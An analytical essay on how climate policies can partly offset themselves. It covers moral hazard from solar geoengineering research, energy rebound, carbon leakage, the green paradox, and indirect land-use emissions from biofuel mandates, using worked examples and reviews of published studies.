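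The climate scientist Mike MacCracken gave a different reason not to worry. Wind and solar power are now so cheap, he argued, that countries won't go back to coal and oil. Corry replied that price isn't the only factor, because companies have large sunk investments in fossil fuels, oil and gas still bring high short-term returns, and the industry's lobbyists are well connected. Cheap renewables do make governments less likely to reverse course, but deterrence also occurs if emissions merely fall more slowly than they otherwise would.

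In 2021, Bodansky and Parker tried to examine the effect on policy directly, using the United Kingdom as a test. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a major report on geoengineering that recommended spending £100 million on research. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. Bodansky and Parker argue that if any rich country had an excuse to relax its efforts to cut emissions, it was this one, because its Conservative governments might have preferred engineering to regulation. Instead, the projects ended in 2014, emissions fell by more than 30% between 2009 and 2021, and in 2019 the country set a legally binding target of net zero emissions.

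This shows that research need not lead to weaker policy. It is weaker evidence on whether research slows cuts a little because, as Bodansky and Parker admit, nobody knows what Britain would have done without the report. The research was also limited, as three short projects gave ministers very little they could have relied on in place of emissions cuts.

The second response in *Solar Climate Intervention*, from a Harvard professor, questions step 3, which assumes that governments weigh climate measures against each other and cut emissions less when something else reduces the damage. Governments have cut emissions far too little for decades, so they evidently don't make this calculation. This is a good objection to the textbook version of the argument, but it doesn't address the risk of lobbying, which works well on governments already looking for reasons to delay.

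### Research, bans and private ventures in 2025 and 2026

More money has gone into the field since Bodansky and Parker wrote. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments. The company Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Researchers, advocates and funders held a private meeting in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

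Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits", had only 13 months of cash left in December 2026 (Kloosterman 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). A customer who bought these credits instead of cutting emissions would be a direct case of deterrence, though the company is so small that the effect on the climate would be negligible.

Some governments have banned geoengineering activities. Florida, for example, made it a crime in 2025 to release substances into the air to change the weather, temperature or sunlight. Concern that research will weaken emissions cuts is not the only motive for such bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes state and federal bans on research and argues that conspiracy theories are a bad reason for them.

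The clearest sign of step 3 is a July 2026 statement by a former adviser to President Trump, who said that embracing solar geoengineering research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline (Hiar 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). Critics have long predicted that someone would make this argument. The statement confirms that the idea is politically useful to people who want to keep burning fossil fuels, but not that it has changed any policy. The Trump administration was already promoting coal for other reasons, so any added effect of geoengineering in the United States is very hard to detect.

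Commercial and strategic interests could make deterrence more likely later. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. A company like Stardust earns more if governments expect to need its product. So far, none of these events shows that a government has cut emissions less because of geoengineering.

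### How small a loss would cancel the benefit

For step 4, the direct gain is the expected value of the research, and the induced loss is the damage from the emissions cuts that it prevents. If V is the value of the research, M is the value of the emissions cuts that would otherwise happen, and d is the fraction of M that deterrence destroys, then

r = d × M ÷ V

Nobody has good figures for the value of emissions cuts or of the research, but the cuts are probably worth much more, because they are the main way to limit climate change and the research may never lead to anything usable. Suppose the cuts are worth 1,000 and the research, apart from its effect on the cuts, is worth 10. Then a 1% reduction in the value of the cuts would cancel out the research's benefit. If the research were worth 100, it would take a 10% reduction. If the research instead alarmed people enough to increase the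 value of the cuts by 1%, research worth 10 would have a net effect of 20.

Risk compensation is very different, because people would usually need to take far more risks to cancel the benefit of a seat belt or PrEP. Experiments that rule out only large effects are therefore reassuring about seat belts, but they can't settle the sign for geoengineering research. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's limit on the change in donations is far too loose to exclude a 1% loss of emissions cuts, even if attitudes translated directly into policy. The games suggest that d could be negative, and the lobbying argument suggests that it could be positive.

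So the parity argument's first premise is more plausible here than it was for safety measures. Someone could defend an average r below 0 or above 1 for solar geoengineering research without contradicting any of the experiments. But this research is a small and unusual part of climate work, and we can't infer anything about wind farms or carbon taxes from its uncertain sign.

A ban doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because a ban can also do harm. If solar geoengineering could prevent many deaths from heat, V might be very large, and a government that knows little about it might still use it in an emergency. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) found that the fear that geoengineering will deter mitigation can do harm even when the fear is mistaken. "Citizens" in the game kept contributing to mitigation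 when a "policymaker" used geoengineering. But policymakers avoided using it because they expected citizens to stop contributing, and everyone ended up worse off.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how to do the research while keeping d low. The Lancaster critic wants binding international standards and public consultation before experiments begin. He or she also faults Harvard researchers for planning a test in northern Sweden without first consulting the local Saami people. Harvard postponed that test in 2021 and later abandoned it. Bodansky and Parker, who defended the test as harmless, support proposals to tie any action on solar geoengineering to action on emissions.

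MacMartin would judge experiments by their physical effects. A test with negligible environmental impact would be acceptable if it answered a useful question, while anything that cooled the planet by 0.1°C would count as deployment. Corry thinks physical size is the wrong measure for this risk, because a government can use even a computer model, which releases nothing into the air, as an excuse to delay emissions cuts.

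## Rebound, leakage and the green paradox in climate policy

Ordinary climate policies, such as efficiency standards and carbon prices, can also undo part of their own benefit. Rebound occurs when people use efficient cars and air conditioners more because they cost less to run. Carbon leakage occurs when a policy that lowers emissions in one country raises them in another. In the green paradox, owners of oil and coal who expect strict climate policy later have a reason to sell more now, so people burn the fuel sooner.

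A rebound of 30% is an r of 0.3 for energy, and a leakage rate of 30% is an r of 0.3 for carbon dioxide. But r for energy can differ a lot from r for carbon. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) describes a Scandinavian model in which more efficient homes had an energy rebound of about 40% and a carbon rebound above 100%. The homes mostly saved electricity that was already low in carbon, so a little extra fossil fuel use elsewhere was enough to raise total emissions.

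### Rebound

Energy economists define rebound as the share of the expected saving that never arrives:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If engineers expect new boilers to save 100 units of energy but the boilers save only 70, the rebound is 30%. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal would increase the amount Britain burned, which would be a rebound above 100%.

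Direct rebound is extra use of a product because it has become more efficient. Suppose a new car needs 20% less fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 5% more. Fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84 of its old level, a saving of 16% instead of 20%. The extra driving cancels a fifth of the expected saving, so the direct rebound is 20%. The owner would have to drive 25% more to cancel the whole saving. The arithmetic is the same as for risk compensation.

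Indirect rebound comes from spending the saved money on other things, which also take energy to make. This usually cancels only part of the energy saving, because petrol is nearly all energy, whereas much of the price of a restaurant meal goes on wages and rent. Prices can also change across the economy. If millions of people buy efficient cars, demand for petrol falls, which lowers its price and leads other people to use more. Economy-wide rebound is the total of all these effects.

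Economy-wide rebound can be several times the direct rebound. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, cites a model of Austrian households in which direct rebound was 8 to 12% and economy-wide rebound was 65%. A researcher who checked only the fuel bills of households with better equipment would miss most of the rebound. A randomised trial wouldn't help much, because a fall in the price of petrol would affect the control group too.

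#### Mexico's new refrigerators and air conditioners

From 2009 to 2012, a Mexican programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) measured the effect using the electricity bills of all the country's residential customers. A new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of the forecast saving, but a new air conditioner increased it. The paper's 2012 version estimated that a new refrigerator cut use by 11 kilowatt hours a month and a new air conditioner raised it by 6, with larger increases in summer.

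The refrigerators seem to have an r of about 0.75, but little of that can be rebound, since nobody runs a refrigerator for more hours because it is cheaper to run. More likely, the forecasts were wrong about how much power the old models used, or people chose bigger new ones. Air conditioners are different, because a family that used to switch one on only during the worst heat can now afford to run it every evening. Their r was above 1 regardless of how much electricity the planners had expected to save. Most of the replacements were refrigerators, so the programme probably still reduced total electricity use.

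The families with air conditioners did benefit from the extra electricity, because it kept their homes cooler. A donor who cares about heat and health as well as emissions could reasonably call that part of the programme a success. Rebound generally brings people some benefit, so an r above 1 for energy doesn't show that a policy did more harm than good.

#### Estimates for whole economies

Most estimates of economy-wide rebound come from simulations of how firms, households and trade respond to prices. Researchers run the simulation with and without an efficiency improvement and compare energy use. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies, whose main estimates of rebound averaged 58%, and 12 studies using other methods, whose estimates averaged 71%. They conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings.

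Individual estimates ranged from about 12% to more than 200% when modellers changed their assumptions. Much depends on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour or machinery, and economists don't agree on that. A 5% efficiency gain in all industries gave a rebound of about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom but more than 130% in a model of Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exports, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales. Some of that extra Scottish power presumably replaced power that English plants would have generated, so a backfire in Scotland doesn't necessarily mean that global energy use would rise.

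Nearly all of these models also assume that efficiency improvements cost nothing. In practice, an efficiency standard often makes the car or boiler more expensive, which leaves people with less money to spend on other things and should reduce the rebound. Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to a global model by Barker and colleagues, which used actual government efficiency policies and included their cost. Its estimate of the rebound in 2030 was 52%.

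*Worldwide Rebound Effects* (Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González, 2025) reports much higher figures, based on what households buy and how much energy goes into it. Counting only direct and indirect rebound, it found backfire in 27 of 48 countries and regions when all types of energy were used more efficiently, and in 39 when only coal was. These results are hard to reconcile with the Austrian ones. Households normally spend the money they save on fuel on things that take less energy per dollar than fuel does, so re-spending alone shouldn't cause backfire in most of the world. Models of this type also hold prices fixed, which leaves out several ways an economy can adjust.

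Statistical studies of the United States put rebound near 100%. *Macroeconomic Time-Series Evidence That Energy Efficiency Improvements Do Not Save Energy*, by Bruns, Moneta and Stern, found that rebound reached about 100% after four years. Santetti used monthly and quarterly data from 1976 to 2024 and allowed rebound to vary over time. Santetti treated unexpected drops in energy use that economic activity and oil prices couldn't explain as efficiency improvements, then tracked energy use for the next five years. Almost all of the saving was gone after about three years. The monthly data showed backfire after improvements in the early 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the economy was growing quickly, but the quarterly estimates mostly stayed just below 100%.

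True rebound may be lower than this. A mild winter also lowers energy use temporarily, and the return to normal weather would look like a rebound. Santetti also removes the trend from the energy data with a filter that normally compares current use with a forecast based on use at least two years earlier. After two years, a permanent saving would be part of that forecast and could largely vanish from the filtered data, which would also look like a rebound of nearly 100%. This filtering problem is specific to Santetti's method, so it doesn't explain the earlier result.

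A reasonable range for economy-wide r is 0.5 to 0.7, though 1 is still possible for the United States over the long run. These values are much higher than those for seat belts or PrEP. They give some support to the parity argument's first premise, but most estimates still imply a positive saving.

An r above 1 is most likely where people want much more of a service than they can afford, as with air conditioning in hot countries that are getting richer. The Breakthrough Institute's *Approaching Backfire* lists a model of Kenya with a rebound of 170 to 350%, and notes that high estimates generally come from poorer countries and productive industries. Energy-intensive export industries are another likely case, since a small cut in costs can win them many new customers.

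Governments can also prevent much of the rebound. In the Austrian model, a 43% tax on fossil fuels cancelled it. If a country has a binding cap on emissions, rebound can make permits more expensive but can't raise emissions from the sources under the cap.

### Carbon leakage

The leakage rate compares the rise in emissions abroad with the cut at home:

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere ÷ fall in emissions at home

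If a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 million as a result, the rate is 15%. This can happen in two main ways. Carbon prices make domestic steel or cement more expensive, so customers buy from abroad and factories may move there. A large region that burns less oil and coal also lowers their world price, so other countries burn more. (Biofuel mandates can cause a similar kind of leakage through land markets, called indirect land-use change.)

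Lower fuel prices can at most cancel the original cut in that fuel. Other countries burn more only because the price has fallen, and a lower price doesn't encourage producers to supply more. r is 1 if producers would sell the same amount at any price, and below 1 if a lower price makes some of them stop drilling. Relocation has no such limit, because a factory can move to a place where production is dirtier. If relocation accounts for a share s of the domestic cut, and foreign factories emit m times as much for the same output, relocation adds s × m to r. If foreign factories are twice as dirty, relocation alone causes a backfire only when it accounts for more than half of the domestic cut.

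#### Forecasts and what happened

Economic models generally predict modest leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies of climate policies adopted by only some countries and found typical rates of 5 to 25%, with an average of 14%. But Babiker (2005) modelled heavy industries that gain from large-scale production and can relocate easily, and found that leakage could reach 130%.

Studies of the EU Emissions Trading System have mostly found less leakage than the models predict. Since 2005 the system has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in manufacturing trade that the system had caused leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe, even though they already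 had sites in several regions and could have moved production easily.

This is good evidence about the policy Europe had, but that policy was mild. Permits were cheap for much of the period and heavy industry received most of its permits free, so companies had little reason to leave. Comparisons between companies or industries also do not show whether lower European demand made fuel cheaper for everyone else.

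The Kyoto Protocol, under which most rich countries accepted limits on their emissions, may have caused much more leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) compared countries' domestic emissions with their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imports and exclude those from making exports. Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% on average but did not reduce footprints. Taken at face value, this means that emissions from imports offset the whole cut, so r was about 1.

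However, countries that accepted Kyoto limits differed from the rest in many ways. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to correct for this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit, on the assumption that membership has no other connection with emissions. That assumption is questionable. China's exports were also growing very quickly in these years, and a country that imported more Chinese steel for reasons unrelated to climate policy would have shown the same pattern of falling domestic emissions and a stable footprint. The result is a reason to take leakage seriously, but it is weak evidence that r was close to 1.

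#### The EU carbon border charge

The EU used to rely on free permits to keep heavy industry from leaving. It is replacing them with a carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. According to Neder's *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), the mechanism has been fully in force since January 2026. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

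Charging for imported raw materials but not for the parts made from them creates a new opportunity for leakage, because a manufacturer can avoid the charge on steel by making steel parts abroad. On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism, announced in the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal would extend the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain from January 2028, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026).

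In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%. Some leakage remains because the charges don't address cheaper fuel on the world market, and because foreign companies can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Europe's charge is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on leakage.

Poorer countries bear some of the cost. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated objections from India, South Africa and others, who see Europe's unilateral carbon price as unfair and as a limit on their industrial development. It also suggests that the charge could attract heavy industry to places with cheap renewable electricity, which would reduce some emissions abroad and could even make leakage negative.

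For a carbon price in a large economy, r for leakage is probably between 0.05 and 0.25, with the relocation part close to 0 under Europe's early rules. Leakage could push r above 1 if a small region charged a high carbon price on goods that are easy to ship, gave its industry no protection, and bought the replacements from much dirtier factories.

### The green paradox

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn popularised the term "green paradox" in 2008. According to the argument, a government that announces a future carbon tax makes it less attractive for oil owners to keep their oil for later. They sell more before the tax starts, so the price falls and people burn more oil in the meantime.

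Suppose, for example, that owners have 100 units of oil to sell over two periods. Each unit costs 30 to extract, the price per unit in each period is 100 minus the number of units sold, and the interest rate is zero. Without a tax, owners sell 50 units in each period at a price of 50 and earn 20 per unit. If they sold more in one period, the price in that period would fall and they would earn more per unit in the other.

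The government then announces a tax of 20 per unit in the second period. If owners kept selling 50 units in each period, they would earn 20 per unit in the first and nothing in the second, so they move sales forward until both periods earn them the same amount per unit. This happens when they sell 60 units in the first period and 40 in the second. The first-period price is then 40, which leaves owners 10 per unit after extraction costs of 30. The second-period price is 60, which also leaves them 10 after extraction costs and the tax. The tax has cut second-period use by 10 units and raised first-period use by 10, so r is 1 in units of oil.

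A much higher tax gives a better result. With a tax of 60, owners sell 70 units now, because any more would push the price below the extraction cost. Later they can sell only 10 units without a loss, so the other 20 stay in the ground.

| Tax in the second period | Burned now | Burned later | Left in the ground | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

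Both taxes increase emissions now, which Gerlagh (2011) called a weak green paradox. A strong green paradox occurs only if the present value of total climate damage also rises. Suppose a unit burned now does 10% more damage than one burned later, perhaps because it warms the planet for longer. The tax of 20 then has an r of 1.1 and backfires, while the tax of 60 has an r of 0.55. A tax of 60 starting immediately would avoid the problem, because owners would have no untaxed period to move their sales into.

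#### Tests with coal and oil

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, studied the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 to limit sulfur dioxide from power stations. The limits began in 1995, so owners of high-sulfur coal had several years to sell more before then. Coal prices fell, and power stations may have burned somewhat more coal, but they didn't switch to coal with more sulfur. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that the mechanism might have operated, but that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox. The programme targeted sulfur, so this is only indirect evidence about carbon policy.

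Two later studies examined the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009, but the effort collapsed in the Senate in 2010. In *Green expectations*, Derek Lemoine (2017) found that the collapse raised the price of coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery. The theory predicts this because coal in the ground is worth more once the threat of a cap has gone. Lemoine estimated that the prospect of the bill may have increased emissions by more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before April 2010, or roughly 0.2% of annual US emissions.

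That test depends largely on one event, Senator Lindsey Graham's withdrawal of support. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in the same week, and it isn't clear exactly when traders learned of Graham's decision. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, avoided relying on a single day. From May 2009 to December 2010, people could bet on whether the United States would adopt a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, and the price of the bet gave a daily estimate of the probability. Norman and Schlenker compared changes in this estimate with the prices of oil for delivery up to two years ahead.

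Oil prices tended to fall when the bill became more likely to pass. Going from no chance of passage to certainty would have lowered them by an estimated 3.4%. On the assumption that a 1% fall in price raises consumption by 0.6% in the long run, passing the bill would have increased world oil use by about 2% before its limits took effect.

Copper and aluminium prices, which also depend on economic growth, didn't respond to the bill's chances, which makes it less likely that something else, such as economic news, moved both prices. Changes in the bet also had no link with the previous day's oil prices. Oil stocks fell along with the price, whereas a drop in demand would normally have increased them. Oil prices also fell in 2015 after a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered deeper emissions cuts. The evidence for coal was weaker, perhaps because air pollution rules already limited its future in the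 United States.

There is decent evidence for a weak green paradox in oil. The debate itself led to only 8 to 10 million tonnes of extra oil being burned, or about one day of world consumption. Passing a bill would have had a larger effect, because the 2% increase could have lasted for years.

#### Whether the fuel stays in the ground

None of these tests measures the strong version, because it depends on how much fuel people burn over many decades. Ten years of 2% higher consumption would use an extra fifth of one year's oil. If a policy then cut consumption by 10% for 30 years, it would save three years' worth, and r would be about 0.07. This estimate assumes that the saved oil is never burned, but in Norman and Schlenker's simplest model, which has no extraction costs, owners eventually sell all of it. A cap that starts in 2050 moves some sales to before 2050 and others to after 2110,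 so r is 1 in barrels. The sales that move to the next century still delay some of the damage.

Norman and Schlenker also discuss a more realistic model by Kellogg (2024), in which oil companies invest in wells that last for decades. If demand falls to zero over 75 years, some new wells are no longer worth drilling, so part of the oil stays in the ground. If 15% of demand still remains by then, such as for planes or plastics, companies extract nearly all of it. The long-run r for oil therefore depends heavily on whether governments and new technology eventually remove almost all demand.

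The green paradox is less of a concern for coal, because there is far more coal than anyone is likely to burn. Its price is also usually closer to the cost of mining, so owners gain less by rushing to sell. For climate policy that covers both coal and oil and becomes strict soon, r is probably well below 1. It could exceed 1 if a government announces a weak tax on cheap oil many years in advance, all the oil still gets burned, and earlier emissions do more damage.

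## Biofuel mandates and the clearing of land elsewhere

Many governments require fuel suppliers to blend in biofuels made from crops such as corn, soybeans, sugarcane and oil palm. Burning ethanol releases about as much carbon dioxide as burning gasoline, but the corn used to make it absorbed that carbon from the air as it grew. However, the field was usually growing something already, often corn for animal feed, and people still want the feed.

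A mandate increases demand for corn, so the price rises. Wheat and soybean prices rise too, because some farmers switch to corn. Higher prices encourage farmers elsewhere to plough up forest or grassland, which releases much of the carbon in the plants and soil into the air. This form of carbon leakage is called indirect land-use change. Banning fuel crops grown on newly cleared land would do little to prevent it, because refineries would buy from existing farms and other farmers would clear land to replace the food.

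Nobody can observe indirect land-use change. A satellite photo can show a new field in Brazil, but not whether the farmer would have cleared it if Americans had used less ethanol. The farmer, who responded only to a price, may not know either. Researchers therefore have to compare the actual world with an imagined one without the mandate. Some simulate world agriculture, while others use past data to estimate how farmers respond to prices. The Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, emphasises that the results depend dramatically on the choice of model and data. That is true, but it is as much a reason to doubt the low estimates as the high ones.

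### How long the fuel takes to repay the clearing

Clearing releases most of its carbon quickly, while the biofuel saves a little each year. The payback time is how long the savings take to catch up:

payback time = emissions from clearing ÷ yearly saving from displaced fossil fuel

Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, modelled an increase in US corn ethanol of 56 billion litres a year, which would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Farmers would not have to replace all of that corn, because an ethanol by-product also feeds animals and higher prices reduce demand. But they would often grow the replacement on land with lower yields, so the model predicted 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil.

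Each new hectare of cropland would release an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 3,790 million tonnes in total. Each hectare of corn used for ethanol would save 1.8 tonnes a year, or about 23 million tonnes a year across all 12.8 million hectares. At that rate, the savings would take about 165 years to offset the release. Searchinger and colleagues report 167 years, presumably from unrounded figures.

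Dividing the payback time by the number of years counted gives the offset ratio, r. Searchinger and colleagues counted 30 years, partly because they thought cuts in that period were especially important, so their r was about 5.6. Over 100 years it would be 1.7, which is still a backfire.

They also tried a more favourable case, in which higher yields supplied 20% of the replacement grain, each cleared hectare released half as much carbon, and ethanol saved twice as much carbon before counting emissions from cleared land. These changes multiply the payback time by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which reduces it to about 34 years. r is then 1.1 over 30 years but 0.34 over 100, so the sign depends on the period chosen.

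Some of the saving in the model comes from people eating less. World meat consumption falls by 0.9%, and about half of the drop in meat and dairy consumption comes from poorer diets in developing countries. Few people would call this a benefit, but it lowers r when measured in tonnes of carbon.

### The dispute over US corn ethanol

Searchinger and colleagues estimated land-use emissions of 104 grams per megajoule of ethanol, more than gasoline's total emissions of 92 grams. Later estimates were much lower. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated about 26 grams, California's air regulator later used about 20, and GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, gives about 7. By all three estimates, corn ethanol is clearly better for the climate than gasoline.

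Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, revisited the question using data from after Congress expanded the US mandate in 2007. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by 31%, and that higher crop prices added 2.1 million hectares of US cropland by 2016, partly because farmers retired less land. Spread over 30 years, the lost carbon came to 29.7 grams per megajoule. Extra nitrous oxide from fertiliser added 9, for a total of 38.7, not counting any clearing abroad.

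Lark and colleagues then replaced the domestic part of each of the three earlier estimates with their own figure. In the table, r is total land-use emissions divided by the emissions saving before counting land use.

| Original estimate | Ethanol compared with gasoline | r | With Lark's domestic figure | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | −21% | 0.6 | +24% | 1.5 |
| California | −24% | 0.5 | +12.5% | 1.3 |
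| GREET | −42% | 0.2 | −3% | 0.9 |

They present these combinations as an illustration and say that someone should redo the whole calculation consistently. Still, the table shows how much the result depends on the estimate of domestic land-use emissions. With the EPA's other figures, ethanol is worse than gasoline if these emissions exceed about 16 grams per megajoule. The EPA had estimated −3.8, and Lark and colleagues estimated 38.7.

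Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*, checked satellite images of two counties and found that many "new" fields had been idle for less than ten years. Such land has had little time to build up carbon, so they think the estimated soil carbon losses could be two to eight times too high in places. They also argue that the earlier estimates already included the fertiliser emissions.

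In *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022), Lark and colleagues say they identified the land from a federal inventory, not from satellite images, and that most of it was leaving a programme that pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other permanent cover for at least 10 to 15 years. They add that their soil equations drew on many grasslands that farmers had once ploughed. On fertiliser, they point out that the EPA counted emissions from land-use change separately, so replacing that part causes no double counting. This is a good answer for the EPA row of the table, but it doesn't settle the question for GREET.

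Halving the soil and plant losses would reduce the domestic figure to about 24, which is still above 16. Leaving out the fertiliser emissions as well would reduce it to about 15, putting ethanol very slightly ahead. So for ethanol to come out ahead, the critics need to be right about more than one of these emissions, or soil carbon losses need to be less than half the estimate.

Taheripour and colleagues argue that ethanol use would have grown without the mandate, because of oil prices and a ban on a rival fuel additive. Lark and colleagues had already subtracted the ethanol that the 2005 law required, and they reply that their results apply to extra corn ethanol whatever caused it. Growth Energy's *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022), a post by an industry group, treats this reply as an admission that the paper doesn't measure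 the effect of the mandate. But if the mandate added less ethanol, it also saved less gasoline, so the net effect shrinks while r stays about the same.

Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, object to the price estimate. They say that corn prices from 2006 to 2021 did not track the amount of corn used for ethanol, and that in 8 of 11 years the estimated no-mandate price was below the cost of growing corn. In *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022), Lark and colleagues say that a simple correlation can't isolate the effect of the mandate when other things also affect prices, and that their no-mandate prices always covered operating costs, the costs that matter when a farmer decides whether to plant.

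Those answers are reasonable, but the price estimate is weaker than the headline suggests, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 70%. If land conversion is roughly proportional to the price increase, the break-even point of 16 grams corresponds to an increase of about 13%, well inside that interval. The published interval for new cropland, 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares, is far too narrow to include this uncertainty.

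If high prices lead farmers to get more from each hectare, they need less new land. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that the poor yields of marginal land would cancel out this gain. Taheripour and colleagues point to the rise in corn yields since 2007, but yields were already rising before the mandate, so only the extra increase it caused should count. Lark and colleagues say that their price estimate already accounts for the effect of prices on yields.

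Lark and colleagues say that their price and land estimates fall within the range of other studies, and that most of the gap comes from emissions per hectare. GREET, for example, predicts that soil gains carbon when farmers plough "cropland-pasture", land that alternates between crops and grazing. According to Lark and colleagues, nearly all field observations contradict this. Both sides agree that measurements from former conservation land are scarce, and the US Department of Agriculture has started to collect more.

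For now, an average r of either 0.2 or 1.5 is defensible for US corn ethanol. The sign of the expected effect on emissions is therefore unclear even for a large policy that has run for years, which is good evidence for the parity argument's first premise. The mandate also harms soil and water. Lark and colleagues estimate that it increased nitrate leaching from farmland by 5.3% and soil erosion by 4.7%.

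### Palm, soy, sugarcane and waste oil

Some biofuels cause far more land-use emissions than corn ethanol. Valin and colleagues (2015), who modelled EU biofuel use for the European Commission, put these emissions at 231 grams per megajoule for palm oil, 150 for soybean oil and 14 for corn ethanol. Palm oil's figure is high partly because growers drain peat soils, which then release carbon for decades. Diesel emits about 90 grams per megajoule in total, so by these figures replacing it with palm or soy biodiesel would increase emissions even if farming and refining caused none.

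The net effect of sugarcane ethanol could have either sign. Searchinger and colleagues calculated a payback time of 4 years if Brazilian cane replaces only tropical grazing land, but up to 45 years if the displaced ranchers clear rainforest. Over 30 years, r would be 0.13 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Switchgrass ethanol has 70% lower emissions than gasoline before counting land-use change, but its payback time would still be 52 years if farmers grew the grass on American corn fields.

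Fuel made from waste avoids the problem only if nobody was already using the waste. The EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) distinguishes used cooking oil that nobody would otherwise have collected from oil diverted from other markets. If a soap maker loses its supply of waste fat and buys palm oil instead, the fuel has indirectly caused demand for palm oil. *India's biofuel blending policy presents serious trade-offs with land use* shows that by-products can have a similar problem. In its model, making ethanol only from molasses, a by-product of sugar, led farmers to plant more cane on natural land. Land-use change then added 6 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2050, whereas under existing trends it removed 13 million.

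### How the law treats the uncertainty

The EU uses a threshold instead of calculating an exact land-use figure for each litre of fuel. A crop is "high-risk" if more than 10% of its expansion since 2008 has been onto land with a lot of stored carbon, after adjustments for peat and yield. Fuels from high-risk crops stop counting towards renewable energy targets by 2030. Palm oil is over the threshold, and in 2019 soy was under it, at 8%.

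This test is easier to apply than an economic model, but it measures where a crop has expanded for any reason, not how much of the expansion biofuels caused. The result can also depend on the years chosen. In April 2026 the Commission adopted a rule that added soy to the high-risk list based on newer data. The European Parliament (2026) objected that the Commission had moved the 2008 starting point, and it voted the rule down on 8 July, according to Biomass Magazine's *European Parliament rejects proposal to classify soybean oil as high ILUC risk*. The vote also blocked a schedule for phasing down palm oil, which Parliament supported. The campaign group T&E, in *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026), lists France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands as already phasing out soy biofuel on their own.

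EU palm oil imports fell by about 5% in the 2025/26 marketing year, and a German growers' group attributes the fall to the changes in the law (Biofuels International, *EU palm oil imports declined further*, 2026). Buyers elsewhere may have taken the oil at a lower price, so the fall doesn't show that palm growers cleared less forest.

Under the EU's 2023 aviation fuel law, fuel from food or feed crops doesn't count towards the quotas. The United States allows crop-based jet fuel under its mandate if its emissions are at least 50% lower than those of petroleum fuel. American output of jet biofuel rose from about 110 million gallons in 2024 to 290 million in 2025. Most of it is made in the same facilities and from the same oils as renewable diesel, so the EPA expects that producing more jet fuel will reduce renewable diesel output and change total biofuel use little.

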